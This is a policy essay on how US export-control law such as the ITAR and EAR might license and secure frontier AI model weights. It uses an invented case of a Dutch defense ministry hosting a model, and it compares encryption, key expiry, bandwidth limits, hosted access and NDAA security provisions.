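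Whether weights count as protected speech is a harder question. No one writes them line by line or can read them as an argument, so they look more like a machine than an essay. But researchers publish weights so that others can examine, test and alter them, which a description in words would not allow. Courts could also protect weights because they help people produce text, although a tool such as a printing press is not speech merely because people use it to produce speech.

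The nearest precedent concerns files for 3D-printed guns. In 2013, the State Department told the group Defense Distributed to take its files offline while officials decided whether the ITAR covered them. The group complied, though copies had already spread to other websites. It later sued on free speech grounds. In 2016, a divided federal appeals court refused to let the group resume posting while the case continued. The majority reasoned that the ban would harm the group only temporarily, while files posted online could remain there forever. The majority did not decide whether the ban violated the First Amendment, but the dissenting judge would have treated the ban as an unlawful prior restraint.

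The same reasoning would help the government in a case about weights, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. It would help only at an early stage, and only if the weights were not already available elsewhere.

The State Department settled with Defense Distributed in 2018 and agreed to allow publication of its gun files, but several US states sued, and a federal judge blocked the change because of faults in how the department had made it. The government moved many firearms and their files from the ITAR to the EAR in 2020. The Commerce Department then narrowed its exclusion for published material. Under § 734.7(c), a file posted online remains controlled if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine to make a gun or its frame. In 2021, an appeals court lifted an order blocking the move to the EAR, finding that Congress had barred courts from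 reviewing the move under the usual administrative law.

Commerce could write a similar exception for weights above some level of danger. As with a printable gun file, someone with the right hardware can use weights without understanding how they work. But the gun exception covers a narrow set of files with one obvious function, while a frontier model also has many harmless uses, such as tutoring and translation. A ban on publishing its weights would suppress far more harmless use, so the government would need stronger evidence of danger to defend it in court. A license requirement for sending unpublished weights to a foreign company would be easier to defend, because the developer would be delivering them to one customer rather than addressing the public.

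## What a control plan for model weights would have to do

Suppose Congress gave a US agency clear power to license model weights, and an AI developer in California agreed to place a copy of its best closed model in a data center that the Dutch defense ministry owns in The Hague. In this invented case, the weights fill 2 terabytes, the model runs on 64 processors, and 4,000 ministry staff use it for translation, logistics and intelligence reports.

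The ministry could instead send its requests to the developer's servers in the United States, but then its secrets would leave the country and the US government could cut off its access overnight. French President Emmanuel Macron raised the danger of a cutoff after the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, at a G7 lunch that President Trump attended. According to Mondaq, he warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models.

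A local copy reduces that risk for the ministry. It also puts the weights in a building where the ministry's administrators control the doors and the network.

### Adapting the ITAR's terms

| Subject | Rule for the Dutch copy | Nearest ITAR tool | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One model, its updates and any copy made from it, on 64 listed processors | An agreement that names items and platforms | Needs changing, because the model has no fixed list of functions |
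| Named users | 12 administrators by name, 4,000 users through staff accounts | The list of people in a technology control plan | Yes, for the administrators |
| Foreign staff | Each employer vets its own people | Nationality rules and the exemptions for partners' employees | Yes in The Hague, but needs changing in California |
| Retransfer | No copy or imitation goes to anyone else without approval | The standard retransfer clause | Yes, as a legal duty |
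| Monitoring | Automatic records, plus a yearly count of processors | Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry | Only for the processors |
| Termination | Decryption keys expire and the ministry destroys its storage drives | Closing notices and return of equipment | Fails without technical help |

An ITAR agreement names a software version and the equipment it runs on. The developer could likewise identify the weights by a cryptographic hash and the processors by their serial numbers. Listing the model's functions would be much harder. The Italian radar agreement can distinguish a bug fix from a new function, but a new version of a general-purpose model may translate better, write better code and find more security flaws all at once.

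Updates would also come too often for individual approval. If the developer released an update every two months, a five-year agreement would have to cover 30 versions. An approval that took the State Department's planned 50 days would arrive about ten days before the next version. The license should therefore cover updates in advance and require a new review only if tests show that a version exceeds a set level of a dangerous ability, such as hacking. It should also cover copies that the ministry trains further or compresses.

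Nobody at the ministry needs to read the model weights. Most of the 4,000 staff will only type requests and read answers, so the ministry can give them access through its ordinary accounts. The 12 administrators who run the machines are a greater risk, and the plan should name each one.

The ITAR's exemption for employees from NATO and EU countries would work well for the administrators. An administrator with Dutch and German nationality could start at once, while the ministry would have to screen one with Dutch and Brazilian nationality or ask for approval. The ITAR's requirement to license foreign researchers individually would cause more trouble at the developer. A license for the Dutch copy could instead approve whole organizations, as Commerce did for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and require each employer to screen people for risky contacts and conduct.

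The ITAR's retransfer clause is useful here because it covers anything a foreign party makes from American technical data. The ministry would need American approval to put a second copy of the weights on a frigate or lend one to a Dutch shipbuilder. A German liaison officer who types a question at a ministry terminal receives no copy, so the license could allow that without a separate approval. But a contractor might train a smaller model on millions of the original's answers and sell it. The license should explicitly cover such imitations, since it is unclear whether the present clause would.

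American officials could count 64 processors and check their seals once a year, much as they do with missiles, but this would reveal little about whether someone had copied the model weights, which can be done in half an hour. The developer would need an automatic record of every machine that requests a decryption key and of how much data leaves the system. It would not need the text of users' prompts, which could show what Dutch intelligence is investigating. The ministry could keep the prompts itself and show them to American officials in The Hague if there were evidence of misuse.

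### What the machines can enforce

A written plan can forbid an administrator to copy the weights, but only the equipment can make copying slow or useless. The time it takes depends on the outbound connection. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, which gives these figures:

| Outbound speed | Full 2-terabyte file | Copy compressed to 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
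| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

**Outbound limits** work because answers are much smaller than weights. If each of the 4,000 staff read 100,000 characters of answers a day, the model would send out about 400 megabytes daily. A 1-megabit-per-second connection could carry that in under an hour, though images and long documents would need more. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes such limits on the computers that hold the company's weights. Anthropic also requires two people to authorize access to the weights and restricts which programs can run on its staff's computers.

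A thief can get around a network speed limit by carrying the file out on a pocket-sized drive or by compressing it, which usually makes the model somewhat worse. In The Hague, the administrators the limit is supposed to restrain also run the network, so they could raise it.

**Encryption in use** reduces the need to trust them. As Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains, companies ordinarily encrypt data while they send or store it, but a computer has to decrypt it to work on it. At that point, anyone with enough control over the machine can read its memory. "Confidential computing" keeps the memory encrypted and isolated, with the keys inside the processor. For the Dutch copy, it could work like this:

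1. The developer encrypts the weights in California and sends the encrypted file to The Hague.
2. A processor there produces a signed report of its hardware and the software it is running.
3. The developer's key server compares the report with the approved list and, if they match, sends a key that only that processor can use.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and answers requests.
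5. The key expires after a set period, and the processor has to ask for another.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* notes that the encrypted model is inert until the third step, so an administrator who copied it would have 2 terabytes of useless data. NVIDIA has published a design for running closed models on customers' premises in this way. The model's provider keeps control of the weights, the customer controls the inputs and where the outputs go, and both can check that nobody has tampered with the system.

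The ITAR's current encryption rule would not fit this arrangement well. If the weights were technical data, sending the encrypted file might not be an export. Sending the key probably would be a release, because it would allow the data to be decrypted outside the United States, even though no person in The Hague could read it. The developer would therefore need its license by the third step.

Hardware-bound keys do not protect against every attack. Someone with a stolen processor and a good laboratory might extract the key or find a flaw in the approved software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) covers the design and security risks of such systems. The keys also do not stop an authorized user from asking the model for help with something harmful.

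They also do not protect the developer's own copy in California. Anthropic designed its 2025 measures to protect weights from non-state attackers. Its policy at the time, quoted in the essay *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from the standard's scope. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to recruit an engineer at a developer with that level of protection than to attack the sealed processors in The Hague.

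**Logs** copied to the developer can show an unknown machine requesting a key or an unusual flow of data. If someone reads the alarm after 30 minutes, it would be too late to stop a theft over a 10-gigabit connection. Over a 1-megabit connection, the thief would have about one ten-thousandth of the file by then, so the outbound limit gives people time to act on the logs.

None of these measures covers what the developer's staff know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), identifies 44 ways in which an AI company can lose its methods, including casual conversations and conference talks. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that would need $100 million of computing to match the Dutch copy today would need about $12.5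 million in two years. Access to the weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, so one theft could help a rival build its next model too.

### Switching the model off

The expiring key would make termination much more effective than it is under the ITAR, but it would also give Washington the switch that Macron warned about. The Dutch already worry about depending on American software updates for their F-35s, and the ministry might refuse a model that the United States could disable within hours.

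The parties would therefore have to negotiate how long the key lasts. With a one-day key, a stolen rack of processors would stop working by the next day, but so would the ministry's own system if the connection failed or the two governments fell out. A 90-day key would give the ministry three months to find a replacement, but might also give a thief three months with a working model.

A key period of 90 days seems reasonable for a close ally, because a missing rack of processors would be easy to notice and the ministry could cut a rack's power or destroy it in an emergency. The contract should also list the grounds on which the developer or the US government may refuse a new key. No key period would help if someone had already extracted a readable copy of the weights.

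### The case for an ITAR-like regime

Under an ITAR-like regime, someone would be legally responsible for every copy of the weights. The developer would have to name the recipient, the recipient would have to promise not to pass the weights on, and anyone who deliberately broke the rules could go to prison. Government reviewers could also check the recipient against intelligence the developer would never see.

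Such a regime could give allies a regular way to obtain the best models, as the ITAR's exemption for Australia and Britain does for weapons. In December 2024, the Carnegie Endowment described an option in which the United States would share AI with a group of close allies and use licenses, among other controls, to keep frontier weights within the group. The Netherlands would probably belong, while India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates would not.

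Officials in two administrations have favored parts of such a plan. The Biden administration's rule on weights, which Commerce never enforced, combined licenses with an exception for companies from trusted countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a list of approved recipients for Mythos 5. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, does not endorse export licensing, but it concludes that government-led rules and strict security standards may be justified if officials believe that frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm.

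Published rules would also improve on how Washington has recently restricted AI. Mondaq notes that nothing about the June restrictions appeared in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for frontier models in August but declined to publish it. A developer planning a five-year contract in The Hague could work with a strict rule more easily than with one it has not seen. But the ITAR would not remove this uncertainty, because the State Department can revoke a license without notice.

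### The case against

Delay would matter more for AI models than for radars. Mondaq reports that in July 2026, US government evaluators judged the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. In May they had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. If an American model's lead lasts six months, a 50-day license review uses up more than a quarter of it.

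**Open-weight rivals** are another option for the ministry, which could download a Chinese model today and run it on its own machines without asking Washington for a key. Mondaq warns that these models carry legal and security risks of their own, and a NATO defense ministry would have good reasons to avoid them. Other buyers might accept the risks to save money. Controls on weights are therefore most useful for abilities that no published model has, and the control on an ability should lapse once a published model has it.

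Much of the burden would fall on international research staff. HSF Kramer notes that the June restrictions caused practical problems for multinational teams, because people in the United States might have been unable to share a tool with foreign colleagues in the same office. The ITAR would make that restriction permanent for work on the weights. A developer that lost researchers as a result might end up with weaker models and weaker security.

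The State Department learns of most ITAR violations from the companies that commit them. Such self-reporting is a poor basis for controlling model weights. A developer can report a missing processor, but it may never learn that someone has copied the weights.

The loss of a single copy could defeat the whole plan. If 20 allied sites each had a 1 percent chance per year of losing a usable copy, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one loss in five years would be 63 percent. Cutting the annual risk at each site to 0.1 percent would reduce that to about 10 percent. The number of sites and the security of each matter far more than the size of the penalty, because a fine several years later would not bring the weights back.

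Allies may object even if they qualify. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would bitterly resent their treatment under the January 2025 rule that sorted countries into tiers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* raises the broader concern that decisions about who may use frontier AI are quietly moving from open politics to national security offices. Reddie doubts that a system built to control things can govern capabilities at all.

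Reddie's doubt applies most strongly to hosted models. In The Hague there is something to control, and the encryption and keys can provide much of that control. The objections about delay and staff are reasons to change the ITAR's procedures, but the risk of losing a copy would remain under any procedure. An ITAR-like license makes sense for a few well-protected sites but would be a poor way to manage hundreds.

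### Hosted access and contract terms

The developer could offer only hosted access, which would avoid placing any copy of the weights abroad and keep every user under its supervision. This is the better choice for most foreign customers, because they don't have secrets that would justify the risk of another copy.

Hosting also gives the United States more control over what each customer can do. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts that countries will receive different versions of the same system, depending on how much Washington trusts them. The Dutch ministry might get a model with its hacking abilities removed, much as some buyers of American radars get an export version. The developer could change that version of the model at any time.

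Keeping the weights in the United States would not stop foreign users from getting dangerous answers from the model. Just Security argues that frontier models can probably generate information that the ITAR controls, and that a foreign adversary may be able to get it through an ordinary account. Code for guiding a missile would be an example. The developer would need filters and checks on its users wherever the weights were stored.

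**Contract terms** alone would be the quickest way to start work in The Hague. The developer and the ministry could agree on inspections, key periods and a payment for any leak without waiting for Congress. But the developer would have trouble enforcing the contract against a foreign government, and a payment would not recover leaked weights. The developer would also have to judge the ministry's security without access to American intelligence.

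The US government can add its own conditions to private deals. Mondaq reports that in January 2026 Commerce agreed to consider exports of certain advanced chips to China case by case if companies met nine conditions. One required cloud providers that receive the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. OpenAI also reportedly agreed to give the government the right to approve some of its customers. Such conditions can cover model weights without a new law, but other companies may not be able to find out what terms they would get.

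### Security standards and the defense acts

**Security standards for developers** would protect the copy in California, which an export license might not. Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to apply them:

| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that binds all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Condition for selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
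| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

Congress has chosen something close to the second approach. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces part of the annual defense authorization act that became law in December 2025. The section requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, expressly including model weights, source code and training methods. The framework must address theft and insider threats. For the most capable systems, contractors would need protection similar to that of national security systems, the networks that handle intelligence and military command. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against how much the measures would slow AI development.

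These requirements would cover the Dutch copy only indirectly. If the Pentagon bought the same model, the developer would probably have to protect its own copy of the weights under the framework. The framework would not bind the Dutch ministry, which would have no contract with the Pentagon.

The framework is also far from enforceable. The act required a progress report to Congress by June 16, 2026, but Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the act set no deadline for the framework itself. Congress wanted the Pentagon to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's existing program for checking contractors' security. In July the Pentagon suspended the next phase of that program to look for ways to reduce paperwork, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

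Two other sections of the act deal with related risks. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) requires a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days and a report on its effectiveness by August 31, 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (AGORA, 2025) orders the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by other states. Companies may help with the guidance but do not have to follow it. Neither section creates a license for sending weights abroad.

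Congress had not finished the defense policy bill for fiscal year 2027 by December 1, 2026, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add limits on chip exports. The House passed its version in July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That version would create a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A separate Senate bill would define the theft of model weights as an incident for companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June called for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI. Lawmakers are thinking about theft, but none of these proposals sets terms for a foreign ministry that lawfully holds a copy of the weights.

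### A purpose-built license

A license designed for weights could combine the ITAR's legal duties with security conditions. The January 2025 rule, an early attempt at this, included an exception for companies from allied countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it would have let those companies store the most advanced American weights abroad only under strict security conditions. Before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no record of how well those conditions would have worked.

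For the Dutch copy, the license could name the developer and the ministry and let each vet its own staff. It could set the required protection using RAND's five security levels for model weights, published in 2024, each of which is meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before. American and Dutch inspectors would test the installation before the developer sent the first key. The license would automatically cover new versions that fell below the agreed danger level, and it would expire once a published model could do as much as the licensed one.

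Reporting would have to be much faster than under the ITAR, which normally gives a company 60 days to complete a voluntary disclosure. If a processor disappeared from The Hague, the ministry should tell the developer within an hour, so that the developer could refuse to issue that processor another key. Both should tell the US government within a day. The license could protect them from penalties if they report promptly and honestly. Otherwise, a ministry that feared losing its model might spend that day looking for the processor instead of reporting it missing.

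This would still be more work than hosted access, and the agency would need staff who can evaluate both key servers and contracts. If it had enough staff to inspect ten sites a year, it should license about ten. The Dutch ministry might have to wait for a license, and could use the hosted model for unclassified work in the meantime.
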